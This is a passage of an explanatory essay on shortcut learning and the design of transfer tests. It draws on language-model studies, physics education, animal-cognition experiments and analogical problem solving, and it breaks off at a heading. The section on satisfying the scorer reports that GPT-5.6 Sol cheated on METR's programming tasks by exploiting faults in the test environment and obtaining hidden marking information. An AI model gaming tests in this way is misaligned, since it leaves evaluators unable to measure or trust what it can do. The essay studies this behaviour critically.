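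The copies did not divide neatly into those that had learned grammar and those that had not. Even 66% is not far above guessing, and linguists do much better. But a later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes two recognisable groups, one that made some use of sentence structure and another that treated a sentence more or less as a bag of words. It also reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the groups occupy separate "basins". Roughly, one can gradually change a network's weights into those of another network in its group while errors stay low, but changing them into those of a network in the other group means passing through networks that make more errors. A network that has settled in the wrong basin is therefore unlikely to reach the other through small improvements.

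BERT is small by current standards, and few people would now build a language system by training it on MNLI alone, so these scores are not a sound basis for predicting how a current model would do on the same sentences. But the explanation for the scores doesn't depend on BERT's size. It requires only a learner that can find more than one solution and a test on which those solutions score equally well.

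### Underspecification

The equation x + y = 10 leaves the answer underspecified, because infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy it, including 3 and 7 or 5 and 5. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the same word to a training procedure that could return many different networks with equally good scores on held-back examples. MNLI resembles the equation in that many different networks can do well on it, as all 100 copies of BERT do.

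Underspecification is one source of shortcuts. Another is data that favour a shortcut over the intended solution. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn these around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph did not show. To get the best score on such photographs, a network has to use the ink. It would then do badly in a clinic where it had to assess lesions before any doctor had marked them. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would not help, and every network trained well on them should have the same fault.

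BERT's retraining showed that a network that used grammar would score just as well on MNLI. The data contain too little information to determine whether a network learns to use grammar or word overlap, so chance differences in training can determine it instead. To detect such underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network several times with different random starts and checked whether its results varied on tests outside the training data. They found such variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records.

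A lack of variation between copies is harder to interpret. All 100 copies of BERT failed on the passives, as we would expect if the data favoured the shortcut. But they all started from the same BERT weights, and a tendency in those weights could have led them to the shortcut even if the data didn't favour it.

D'Amour and colleagues connect their argument to "shortcut learning", a term from a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues also pointed out that many networks can do well on held-back examples while only some have the intended solution. D'Amour and colleagues add that networks with the same design and data can end up with different shortcuts.

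### A thousand physics problems

People can practise for years on problems that don't require the intended solution. *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems* (Kim and Pak, 2002) describes students in Korea who had done a huge number of textbook exercises and still had basic misconceptions about physics.

Suppose an exercise asks how high a ball will rise if it is thrown straight up at 20 metres per second. A student can list the quantities in the question, look for a formula that contains them, and find v² = 2gh. Taking g as 10, she gets the right answer, 20 metres. The same procedure will get her through most of the exercises in the chapter, and she will become quicker at it.

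A teacher could then ask her which forces act on the ball when it is halfway up, ignoring air resistance. The only one is gravity, but many students add an upward force left over from the throw because they think a moving object needs something to keep pushing it. The question contains no numbers, so she can't answer it by matching quantities to formulas. This makes it a diagnostic case for that method, and a textbook of calculations may never include one.

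The exercises taught the students to choose a formula and use it correctly. Like Faloon's use of running times, this skill counts as a shortcut only if the tester meant to test something broader, in this case an understanding of forces.

### Examples explained, question missed

HANS and the question about forces both use cases that were rare or missing in training. A shortcut can also arise within a single puzzle, when a solver finds a wrong rule that fits every example it has been given. *BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens to several trained models.

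The models were trained on pairs of small pictures, showing coloured shapes before and after a hidden rule changed them. The rule might turn a shape, move it or fill it in. Each level of training had 250,000 pairs, with no labels showing which rule produced each pair. In the test, a model was given two to five pairs made by the same rule and had to apply that rule to a new picture.

The simplest tasks had one shape and a one-step rule. Even on these, a model that represented each rule as a single list of continuous numbers explained every example but got the new picture wrong in 23.51% of tasks. This happened in 8.48% of tasks for a model that used a single code of discrete symbols, and in 2.36% for NEO, which builds its rules from a shared stock of learned operations. Baek and colleagues suggest that the failed rules fitted the particular example pictures without capturing a change that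 would work on others. A list of continuous numbers can probably encode more details of particular pictures than a choice from a small stock of operations can.

A model can have a low figure of this kind because it often fails to explain the examples, since those failures aren't counted. But NEO also got further through the training levels than the other models, so its low figure isn't simply a sign of weakness. Letting the continuous model adjust its numbers to fit the examples more closely didn't solve the problem, because it introduced about as many wrong answers as it corrected.

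NEO had more trouble once there were two shapes. In 25.43% of the one-step tasks where only one shape should change, it made the right change to the wrong shape. In one task, it changed the shape furthest to the right. The correct rule was to change the first shape in reading order, top to bottom, and left to right within each row. The two rules picked the same shape in both examples but different shapes in the new picture.

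Baek and colleagues had tried to prevent such ambiguity. If the selection rules that fitted the examples gave different answers to the test picture, they added more examples, up to five. But this kind of test never used a rule about the rightmost shape. Two examples would have been enough for a solver that had learned from training which rules were in use, but NEO also considered a rule that its training should have ruled out. The number of examples needed therefore depends on which rules the solver considers.

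These are simple pictures and small models. NEO's operations also did not always have the same effect, so some of its errors may come from carrying out a rule badly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model from OpenAI that had not trained on these pictures, got between 51% and 64% of the first-level tasks right, below the 80% required to pass. We can't tell from that score whether it found a wrong rule or misapplied a right one. Large models can find unintended rules, as some did on the grid puzzles in the ConceptARC test.

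### Satisfying the scorer

A better test could expose each of the shortcuts described so far by including cases it gets wrong. Adding cases may not help when the fault is in the scoring. An automatic scorer accepts whatever meets its criterion, so a learner that has found a way to meet it without doing the task can keep scoring well on new cases marked by the same scorer.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had this difficulty when it tried to find GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

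GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about the marking that the task was meant to keep hidden.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. This assumes that the model could not have honestly done any task on which it cheated. Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours, which would be a correct measure of programming ability only if the model could have done all those tasks without cheating. Excluding the runs gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about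 a capable model.

A run in which the model cheated shows that it can cheat on that task, but not whether it could have done the work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other test results from OpenAI. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.) METR also believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate may partly reflect how the test was worded.

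A program can also satisfy a scorer without breaking any rules. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Epoch AI explains that a model receives the code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch. The scorer then runs some tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and some that passed before and should still pass. A patch that passes them all is right on the cases tested, but the project's maintainers ask for more than that when they decide whether to merge it.

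To measure the difference, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. Maintainers disagree about what is acceptable, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted 68% of those. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On the adjusted scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the automatic scorer did.

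Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. These are shortcuts in the ordinary sense, because they work on the tested cases but fail on others that matter to the project. Maintainers rejected other patches because the code was wordy or did not follow the project's conventions. Such a patch might give the right result every time, but maintainers usually care how it does so because they will have to read and change the code later.

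An earlier and smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), estimated how much work such patches still need. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge, although four had passed all the tests. They roughly estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each of these four. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do a task from scratch. All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and one did not do what the task asked. Cheating cannot explain why these patches passed, because the model never saw the tests and METR excluded runs in which it had found the human solution online.

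Neither comparison shows that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a developer whose patch is rejected normally revises it after reading the maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults.

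## How to build and score a transfer test

McCoy and colleagues could write HANS, the test that BERT failed, because they had already guessed that a program might rely on overlapping words. A tester should therefore begin by writing down the intended solution and the shortcuts a learner is most likely to have found instead.

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether her pupils can tell which of two decimals is larger. The intended solution is to compare the tenths, and then the hundredths if the tenths are equal. Some pupils may ignore the decimal point and judge 0.45 larger than 0.3 because 45 is more than 3. Others may have learned that hundredths are smaller than tenths and concluded that a number with more digits after the point is always smaller.

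| Question | Correct answer | Ignoring the point | More digits means smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 0.7 larger than 0.4? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is 0.6 larger than 0.45? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is 0.45 larger than 0.3? | Yes | Yes | No |

A worksheet of questions like the one about 0.7 and 0.4 can't distinguish these methods. Comparing 0.6 with 0.45 is diagnostic for pupils who ignore the decimal point, but pupils who think more digits means a smaller number get it right for the wrong reason. Each case is diagnostic only for a particular shortcut, so the teacher needs some pairs where the longer decimal is smaller and some where it is larger. She should also reverse half the questions so that a pupil who always says yes doesn't get full marks.

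### Controls and predicted errors

A pupil who says 0.45 is larger than 0.6 may be ignoring the decimal point, or numbers of unequal length may confuse her. Comparing 0.45 with 0.3 is a control, because the lengths are just as unequal but ignoring the point gives the right answer. If she gets such questions right and the others wrong, unequal length does not explain her mistakes. A good control version keeps every difficulty of the diagnostic version except the one that separates the intended solution from the shortcut.

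The teacher also needs a baseline group that takes the test without the lesson. If most of them pass, a pass is poor evidence that the lesson taught anything. Some testers add a group that gets a hint, to find out whether learners know a method but don't think to use it.

Animal researchers use control versions to test whether an animal has learned how something works or only which visual cue predicts food. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, describe a test in which an ape could pull one of two strings with food tied to the end. One string had a 5 cm gap in the middle. Eight of 12 chimpanzees and bonobos learned to pull the whole one. They might have known that a broken string can't move food, or they might have learned that pulling the side with a gap never brings food. In the control, a lid hid the middle of the strings, and the experimenters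 stuck a broken string and a whole one to the lid, directly above the real ones. The gap on the lid was just as reliable a cue, but none of the 12 learned to use it in 100 trials. So associating a gap with no food is unlikely to explain the apes' success, although they may also have attended less to strings on a lid.

*Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* describes a similar result with New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild. The crows quickly learned to drop large stones rather than small ones to get food, but failed when large objects only marked where food was hidden.

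Errors can be informative even when the learner succeeds. Some of these crows had learned to release food by pushing a platform with their beaks. When experimenters moved the platform out of reach down a tube, the crows dropped stones on it. They might have understood that the platform needs a hard enough push, or only that something has to touch it. If they understood only contact, they should sometimes drop objects too light to work. Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?*, gave crows heavy objects and very light ones, and the birds that solved the task showed no preference for the heavy ones. This is evidence that they didn't understand force. It doesn't show that they understood contact, because they may have been trying to reach the platform with the stones and dropped them when they proved too short.

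### Scoring the decimals test

Suppose the teacher sets 100 ordinary yes-or-no questions, and ignoring the decimal point gives the right answer to 95 of them. Suppose too that every pupil slips on 2% of questions, whichever method she uses. A pupil with the intended solution can expect 98 marks. A pupil who ignores the decimal point can expect 93.1 marks from the 95 questions where her method works and 0.1 from the other five, where only a slip gives the right answer. Her total is about 93, which most teachers would consider a good mark.

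On 20 diagnostic questions, the pupil with the intended solution can expect to get 19.6 right, and the pupil with the shortcut 0.4. A pupil who guesses should get about 10 right, so a score near zero is evidence of a shortcut, as BERT's was on HANS.

The ordinary test is even less informative if the teacher doesn't know how careful her pupils are. A pupil who understands decimals but slips on 7% of questions will also score about 93 on it, and can expect 18.6 on the diagnostic questions. The teacher could also have told the two pupils apart by looking at which ordinary questions they got wrong. The careless pupil's seven errors will be scattered, so on average only about a third of an error will fall among the five questions where the shortcut fails, while the pupil with the shortcut will usually get all five wrong.

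If both pupils slip 2% of the time, a right answer to one diagnostic question is 49 times as likely from the pupil using the intended method (98% against 2%). On a question where the two methods agree, it is equally likely from either pupil. One diagnostic question therefore gives more evidence about which method a pupil is using than any number of the others. Asking 20 is still sensible, because one question might be badly worded, or a pupil might switch between methods. A pupil who ignores the decimal point half the time will score about 10 out of 20 on the diagnostic questions, like someone guessing, but will do well on controls such as 0.45 and 0.3.

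### Changing the surface or the structure

Many transfer tests change a problem's surface features but keep its structure. In an experiment that Seed and colleagues describe, small monkeys called cotton-top tamarins learned to get food by pulling a whole cloth rather than a torn one. They still chose well after most changes to the cloth's colour, shape or texture. Pigeons that had learned a similar task failed when the material's shape and colour changed, which suggests they had relied on its appearance.

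A pass of this kind is limited evidence, because a shortcut can also work on the changed problem. The tamarins could have solved nearly all their new problems by avoiding a visible gap between themselves and the food. And a failure may have little to do with the original solution. Great apes chose correctly between strings or cloths without training, but in six trials with two wooden canes they did no better than chance. Testing them only with canes would have badly underestimated their ability.

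A transfer test can also change the structure and keep the surface, so that a learner who relies on appearances will repeat an answer that is now wrong. HANS did this by using the same words in a different order. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli did it with chimpanzees by placing the two halves of a broken tool end to end, so that it looked whole. He had shown them that it was broken, but they didn't avoid it. A learner using the shortcut should make a particular error, and that error is stronger evidence of the shortcut than a general drop in performance. However, a learner who has the solution may overlook the change, as people do with trick questions, and the chimpanzees may have forgotten the demonstration or not paid attention to it.

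Testers can use both designs on the same learner. A pupil who can compare 0.6 and 0.45 metres of ribbon as well as bare numbers has handled a new surface. The teacher can then ask which runner was faster, one who took 9.6 seconds or one who took 9.45. The decimals look much the same, but the correct answer is now the runner with the smaller number.

### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call transfer "near" when the new situation resembles the old one, as when a mechanic repairs a familiar kind of engine in a new model of car. They call it "far" when the new situation seems quite different, as when a chess player applies a principle of chess to politics. They have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) attribute the lack of progress to researchers comparing studies in which the transfer was far in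 different ways. They propose nine dimensions for describing what a study tested.

Three of these concern what transfers. The learned skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. Performance may change in speed, accuracy or approach. The memory demands depend on whether the learner is told which method to use or has to think of it herself. The other six describe how much the new situation differs from the old. For a lesson on decimals, they might look like this.

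| Dimension | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Other decimals in mathematics | Measurements in biology |
| Physical context | The same classroom | A workshop |
| Time | The same day | A year later |
| Purpose | Another school exercise | Choosing a drill bit |
| Social context | Working alone again | Working in a group |
| Modality | Written questions again | Spoken questions |

A test can be near on some dimensions and far on others. Barnett and Ceci therefore think it is a mistake to look for a single figure for the size of far transfer. If a pupil fails a test in a workshop a year after the lesson, her teacher can't tell whether the delay, the place or the purpose caused the failure. Changing one dimension at a time would show which matters, but it requires more tests.

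A test that differs more from the original lesson is not necessarily better at exposing a shortcut. Suppose a pupil compares decimals by ignoring the decimal point. The question about 0.6 and 0.45 can reveal this on the afternoon of the lesson, in the same room and on the same kind of worksheet. Months later, in a shop, she could use the same shortcut to compare prices such as £0.60 and £0.45 and be right every time, because prices always have two decimal places.

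### How much a pass or a failure shows

Some learners who have the intended solution still fail the test because they don't realise that it applies or struggle to apply it, as the teaching review *Transfer* points out. How strongly a failure suggests that a learner lacks the solution therefore depends on how often learners who have it fail compared with learners who don't.

Suppose that before the test a learner is equally likely to have the intended solution or a shortcut. Learners with the solution fail 30% of the time, and learners with the shortcut fail 95% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

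P(shortcut | fail) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.76

P(solution | pass) = (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.93

Counting learners gives the same result. Of 200 learners, 100 have the solution, and 30 of them fail. Of the 100 with the shortcut, 95 fail. That makes 125 failures, of which 95 (76%) come from learners with the shortcut. Of the 75 who pass, 70 (93%) have the solution.

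In this example, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. Learners with the solution are 14 times as likely to pass as those with the shortcut (70% against 5%), whereas learners with the shortcut are only about three times as likely to fail (95% against 30%). If only 1% of learners with the solution failed, a failure would put the probability of a shortcut at 99%. It therefore helps to remove unfamiliar equipment, confusing instructions and tight time limits, which can make these learners fail. Making the test harder for the shortcut would barely help, because even if every learner with the shortcut failed, a failure would raise the probability of a shortcut only to 77%.

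Repeating a transfer test may not strengthen the evidence that a learner used a shortcut. Two failures would together raise the probability of a shortcut to 91% if they were independent, but a pupil who fails because she can't read the instructions will fail again for the same reason, so her second failure adds no evidence.

The starting odds also matter. In a class where 90% of pupils have the solution, a pupil who fails has only a 26% chance of having the shortcut. The 93% figure for a pass assumes that there is only one shortcut. If 20 of the 100 learners with a shortcut have a different one that the test doesn't catch, and they pass as often as learners with the solution, then a pass makes the solution only 80% likely.

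### The trap tube

For three decades, researchers have used one test to find out whether animals understand that unsupported objects fall, and they have redesigned it repeatedly as they found faults in it. Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys*, gave it to four capuchins that could already push food out of a tube with a stick. The new tube had a hole in the middle with a small trap beneath it, and the food lay to one side of the hole. A monkey that put the stick in at the end farther from the food pushed the food out, while one that used the nearer end pushed it into the trap.

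After 140 trials each, three monkeys were still at chance. The fourth, Rb, was right 95% of the time over its last 60 trials. Always using the end farther from the food gives the right answer whenever the hole is in the middle, so Rb could have done this without knowing anything about holes. Visalberghi and Limongelli therefore moved the hole towards one end and put the food between the hole and the middle of the tube, so that the farther end was wrong. Rb was right in only 20% of these trials. They also turned the tube upside down, which left the hole harmless on top, and Rb went on avoiding it.

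In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) tested five chimpanzees, two of which learned to avoid the trap. When the hole was off centre, one of the two made a mistake only on its first trial, and the other made three mistakes in 30 trials. Limongelli and colleagues concluded that the two were not using the distance rule and probably understood the effects of their actions. But both made early mistakes, so they may have started with the distance rule and dropped it after losing some food. When a learner sees the result of each answer, only the first few trials are a clean test of what it already knew.

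The upside-down trap became a standard control. In 2000 Povinelli and James Reaux reported that Megan, their one successful chimpanzee, had used the end farther from the food in 39 of 40 trials when the trap was upside down and therefore harmless. They took this to show that she didn't understand how the trap worked.

Psychologists at the University of Redlands tried the task on ten students in 2005, using chocolates. The students avoided a working trap in all 50 trials where they could. When the trap was upside down and the chocolate was nearer one end, they used the farther end in 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had. Using that end moves the chocolate the shortest distance. In a related task, 19 students looked at drawings of a table with a harmless hole on one side and two rakes, either of which could bring in a reward. Although these students plainly understood holes, 15 or 16 of them,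 depending on the drawing, chose the side without the hole, and most explained that the reward was less likely to be lost there.

An upside-down trap doesn't show whether an animal understands how the trap works. The animal gets the food whichever end it uses, so even one that understands has no reason to stop avoiding the trap. Seed and colleagues point out that choosing at random isn't good evidence of understanding either. The animal might have learned a very specific visual cue that it no longer recognises upside down.

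The original task also required animals to push food away from themselves, a difficulty unrelated to traps. Mulcahy and Call let ten apes push or pull, and nine preferred to pull. Three learned to avoid the trap, after 44 trials on average, and all three stopped avoiding it when it was upside down. In another experiment, 20 chimpanzees faced a table with a hole in it. They chose at chance between two rakes already in position, but 80% of them raked from the correct side on their first trial when they had a single rake to place themselves.

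To avoid the problem with the upside-down trap, Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton (2006), in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, built a tube with two traps, only one of which worked. The working trap had a black disc at the bottom, so food fell in and stayed there. The harmless trap either had a disc at the top, which food could slide across, or had no disc, so food fell through to where the bird could reach it. Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap in 30 to 140 trials. All seven also succeeded at once when the experimenters replaced one kind of harmless trap with the other. But they could still have been following a simple rule of avoiding a disc at the bottom.

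In the final tests, the experimenters put the two previously harmless traps in the same tube, with only one harmless in each version. In one version, they blocked the ends of the tube, so a rook had to pull the food away from the disc and let it drop through the open trap. In the other, they lowered the tube onto the shelf, so food that dropped was lost and the rook had to pull it across the disc. No fixed rule about the disc works in both. Six of the seven rooks were at chance in both versions, as expected if they had learned only to avoid a disc at the bottom, since neither trap had one. The seventh, a female, solved both. If solving a version means getting at least 15 of 20 trials right, a bird choosing at random would solve both about once in 2,300 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with seven birds. Tebbich and colleagues suggest that she may have worked out an abstract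 rule without understanding the forces involved.

It is hard to say how often a rook that understood falling would fail these tests. As a rough comparison, Seed and colleagues gave a similar box to two- and three-year-olds, and 11 of the 12 who solved the first task also passed both final tests, so the tests aren't hard for a young child. All eight chimpanzees learned the first task using their fingers, but only one passed both final tests. When the chimpanzees got a new apparatus of a different size, shape, colour and material, they solved it rapidly, while all but one of the chimpanzees without that experience failed to solve it in 150 trials. What the experienced chimpanzees had learned didn't depend on how the first box looked, but most of them couldn't adjust it when the traps changed roles.

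In 2009 Alex Taylor and his colleagues gave a single-hole version of the tube to six New Caledonian crows. Three learned it, and they still succeeded when the experimenters removed irrelevant features such as the hole's blue rim. The same three then solved the trap table, which looks quite unlike the tube and has the crow choose between two pieces of food, one of them behind a hole. The three crows that had failed on the tube also failed on the table.

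Taylor's group gave the table to eight crows that had no experience with the tube, because the successful crows might simply have been cleverer and able to solve the table without that experience. None of the eight did better than chance. If half of all crows could solve the table without experience with the tube, the probability of all eight failing would be one in 256. The one-half figure is only an estimate from six birds, but the result makes it more likely that experience with the tube helped.

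The crows failed one version of the tube, which had two holes, only one of them with a base that would trap the food. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, infers that the crows had learned that food is lost at a hole, but not that it is lost because it falls. A bird that understood falling should have seen why the base mattered. Taylor does not conclude that crows can't reason about gravity, because changing the materials or the permitted actions has often turned failures into successes. Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, is more pessimistic about whether such experiments can ever settle the question, and considers the field stuck on intractable problems.

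Taylor proposes a series of tests that use nearly the same apparatus. An animal would first have to infer where a hidden object is, then that a hidden person is moving something, and finally that something it can never see, such as gravity, is the cause. If a crow passed the first two tests and failed the last, the apparatus probably wouldn't explain the failure.

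## When the learner has the solution but does not recognise the problem

A crow that fails the trap table may have learned from the tube that food is lost at holes, but not connected the table with the tube. An experimenter can point out the connection to a person, though not to a crow. If the person then succeeds, he probably had the solution before the hint.

To transfer a solution, a person has to remember the earlier problem, work out which of its parts correspond to which parts of the new one, and adapt the solution where the two differ. Psychologists call these steps retrieval, mapping and adaptation, and Novick and Holyoak (1991) treat them as separate. Failure at any step may lead to a blank answer, so a blank answer alone does not show which step failed.

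### The radiation problem

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) studied the steps with a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue they pass through. Weak rays harm neither. How can a doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue? One answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that they add up only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this, and both had help from him.

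Before setting the puzzle, Gick and Holyoak had some students read about a general who needs his whole army to capture a fortress. Many roads lead there, but they are laid with mines that only a large force will set off. The general sends small groups down different roads so that they arrive at the same time.

To use this story, a student has to match the fortress to the tumour, the army to the rays, and the roads to paths through the body, which the puzzle doesn't mention. She also has to adapt the general's plan. The general can divide his army, but a doctor may need several machines to produce several weak rays. The doctor also can't hold rays outside the tumour until the others arrive, as the general can with soldiers outside a fortress.

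In one experiment, 76% of students who could look back at the story and knew it might help proposed at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8% of students who had no story. In another, 27 students memorised three stories, supposedly to test their recall, with the general's story second. After a short break, they got the radiation problem. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, without saying which, and 11 of the 12 solved it. Only 3 of the other 15 did, two of them incompletely, and those two said they hadn't considered using the stories.

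| What the students had | Proposed converging rays (%) | Number of students |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 8 | 50 |
| The general's story and two others, no hint | 20 | 15 |
| The general's story alone, no hint | 41 | 17 |
| The general's story and two others, with a hint | 92 | 12 |

The students with and without a hint had recalled the general's story about equally well, getting around 33 of its 43 statements. So most of those who failed knew the story but didn't think of it as relevant. Participants in the 1974 river-crossing study also needed someone to tell them that their two puzzles were related. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, and the hint again raised the solution rate.

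These rates show how much a hint can improve a transfer test. Suppose a student is equally likely to know or not know the general's story. Without a hint, 80% of students who know the story fail, and so do 92% of those who don't. If the student fails, the probability that she doesn't know the story is 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.80), or 53%, only slightly above the 50% before the test. With a hint, only 8% of those who know the story fail, so a failure raises that probability to 92%, assuming that the hint doesn't help students who never read the story. Both figures are rough because the samples are small.

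Some students fail even with a hint. In a further experiment, 37 students read the general's story without the other two. Sixteen proposed converging rays before any hint, two of them before reading the story. Of the other 21, 12 proposed the solution after a hint, so they could use the story once they knew it was relevant. The remaining nine never did, so they had some other difficulty. A second try alone probably doesn't explain the 12 successes, because none of the students who read an irrelevant story found the solution afterwards, although there were only ten of them.

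Gick and Holyoak also made the story harder to match to the problem. In another version, the general sends small groups down the roads to put on a parade that the whole country can see. His plan is the same, but he isn't attacking anything, and it hardly matters that the groups meet at the fortress. Although students could reread this story and knew that it might help, only 49% proposed converging rays, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack.

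A student can match the story to the problem and still fail to adapt its solution. One student, who had read a version in which the general tunnels under the mines, matched the mines to the healthy tissue. The student then got stuck because an army can go beneath mines, which lie near the surface, but healthy tissue surrounds the tumour on every side.

People don't always apply a solution to a new problem, even when they found it themselves. When 45 students tried to solve the general's problem on their own, 22 thought of sending small groups down different roads. Only nine of those 22 later proposed converging rays, although the instructions encouraged them to use their earlier answers. Most students had suggested several plans for the general, so some may not have gone back to the useful one.

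Reading two stories can help people notice the connection. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, predicted that people who learn from several examples would form a schema, a general description of what the examples have in common. Here it might be "if one strong force would do damage on its way, send many weak ones that meet at the target". Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that students in that study read two stories with this solution, such as the general's, before trying the radiation problem. Those who wrote a better schema were more likely to solve it. That fits the prediction, although abler students might do better at both.

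The benefit of a second story can be short-lived. In an experiment by Catrambone and Holyoak, summarised in *Using instruction checks to measure source understanding in analogical transfer* (Ross and Ormerod, 2024), students saw the problem a week after the stories. Only one of 15 who had compared two stories solved it, which is no better than students do with no story. When the experimenters reworded the problem to resemble the stories, three of 13 solved it. In a later experiment, seven of 11 students succeeded after following a detailed script to compare three stories. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) still consider comparing examples the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer.

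### From algebra to physics but not back

Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, chose two topics that American students usually study in the same school year but in different classes. One is arithmetic progressions, lists of numbers that rise by the same amount each time. Suppose a mechanic has to cut nine metal rods, each longer than the one before by the same amount. The shortest is 6 feet long and the longest is 10 feet. The average rod is 8 feet long, so he needs 9 × 8 = 72 feet of metal.

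The other topic is motion with constant acceleration. A jet speeds up steadily for 8 seconds, covering 25 metres in the first second and 375 in the last. The distance it covers in each second rises by the same amount every time, so the average is 200 metres per second and the total is 8 × 200 = 1,600 metres. Both totals are the number of terms multiplied by the average of the first and last terms. Teachers and textbooks seldom mention that the topics are related.

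Twelve able ninth-graders in Pittsburgh took part in the main experiment. Six studied a chapter on arithmetic progressions and six a chapter on acceleration, and they kept rereading until they had corrected every mistake on a test. The next day each group got problems on the other topic, presented as a pretest for another chapter. Nobody mentioned a connection. The algebra students applied what they had learned to 13 of the 18 physics problems (72%), and all six did so at least once. The physics students applied what they had learned to 2 of the 18 algebra problems, and the same student solved both.

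Both groups nevertheless got 94% of the new problems right. The physics students usually worked out the length of each rod and added the lengths up, which took nearly four minutes, about twice as long as the algebra students needed for the jet. They could already solve most problems of this kind before the lessons, but more slowly. Marking only the answers would therefore have shown no difference between the groups. Bassok and Holyoak found one because they recorded each student's method.

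They explain the asymmetry by what students learn about when a method applies. In algebra lessons, the examples involve savings, rods or seats in an auditorium, and the symbols stand for any quantity. Students learn to use the formulas whenever something increases by a constant amount. In physics lessons, the symbols stand for speed, time and acceleration, with units such as metres per second. Students learn to use the formulas when a body moves in a straight line and speeds up steadily. An algebra student can therefore treat the jet's speed as another quantity that increases by a constant amount, while a physics student has to think of an analogy between a row of rods and a moving object.

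Recordings of the students thinking aloud fit this account. The algebra students gave no sign of finding the physics problems unfamiliar. The one physics student who made the connection was working on a problem about a tree whose diameter grew steadily from 8 mm to 56 mm. She noticed that this was "something like acceleration" and tried using 8 mm as the beginning speed, though she wasn't sure she was allowed to. By the time she reached the problem about the rods, she was talking about a "first amount" instead of a speed, so working through the analogy may have made her idea of the method more general.

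To test whether moving objects make poor examples, Bassok and Holyoak taught arithmetic progressions to 22 college students and gave ten of them only motion problems as examples. Those ten then used the formulas on 85% of problems about money or people, so the motion examples were not what had held the physics students back. In another experiment, all the students learned the algebra equally well, but 12 of them read an explanation of accelerated motion, without formulas, just before the physics problems. Only 4 of those 12 used the algebra on any of the problems, compared with 16 of the 20 who had read a general introduction to physics or just a short heading. The explanation seems to have made the problems look like a different subject.

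Experts may recognise more problems in their subject partly because they classify them differently. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked beginners and people with advanced training in physics to sort textbook problems into groups. The beginners tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as inclined planes or pulleys. The experts grouped problems by the physical law that solves them, such as the conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common. *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories* adds that people often can't solve a problem unless they represent it as an expert would.

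Sorting is only indirect evidence about transfer, though. Bassok and Holyoak note that even the beginners recognised fairly wide groups of problems as alike. They also note that such studies did not test whether people who sort problems well also transfer solutions between them.

### Children who work in markets

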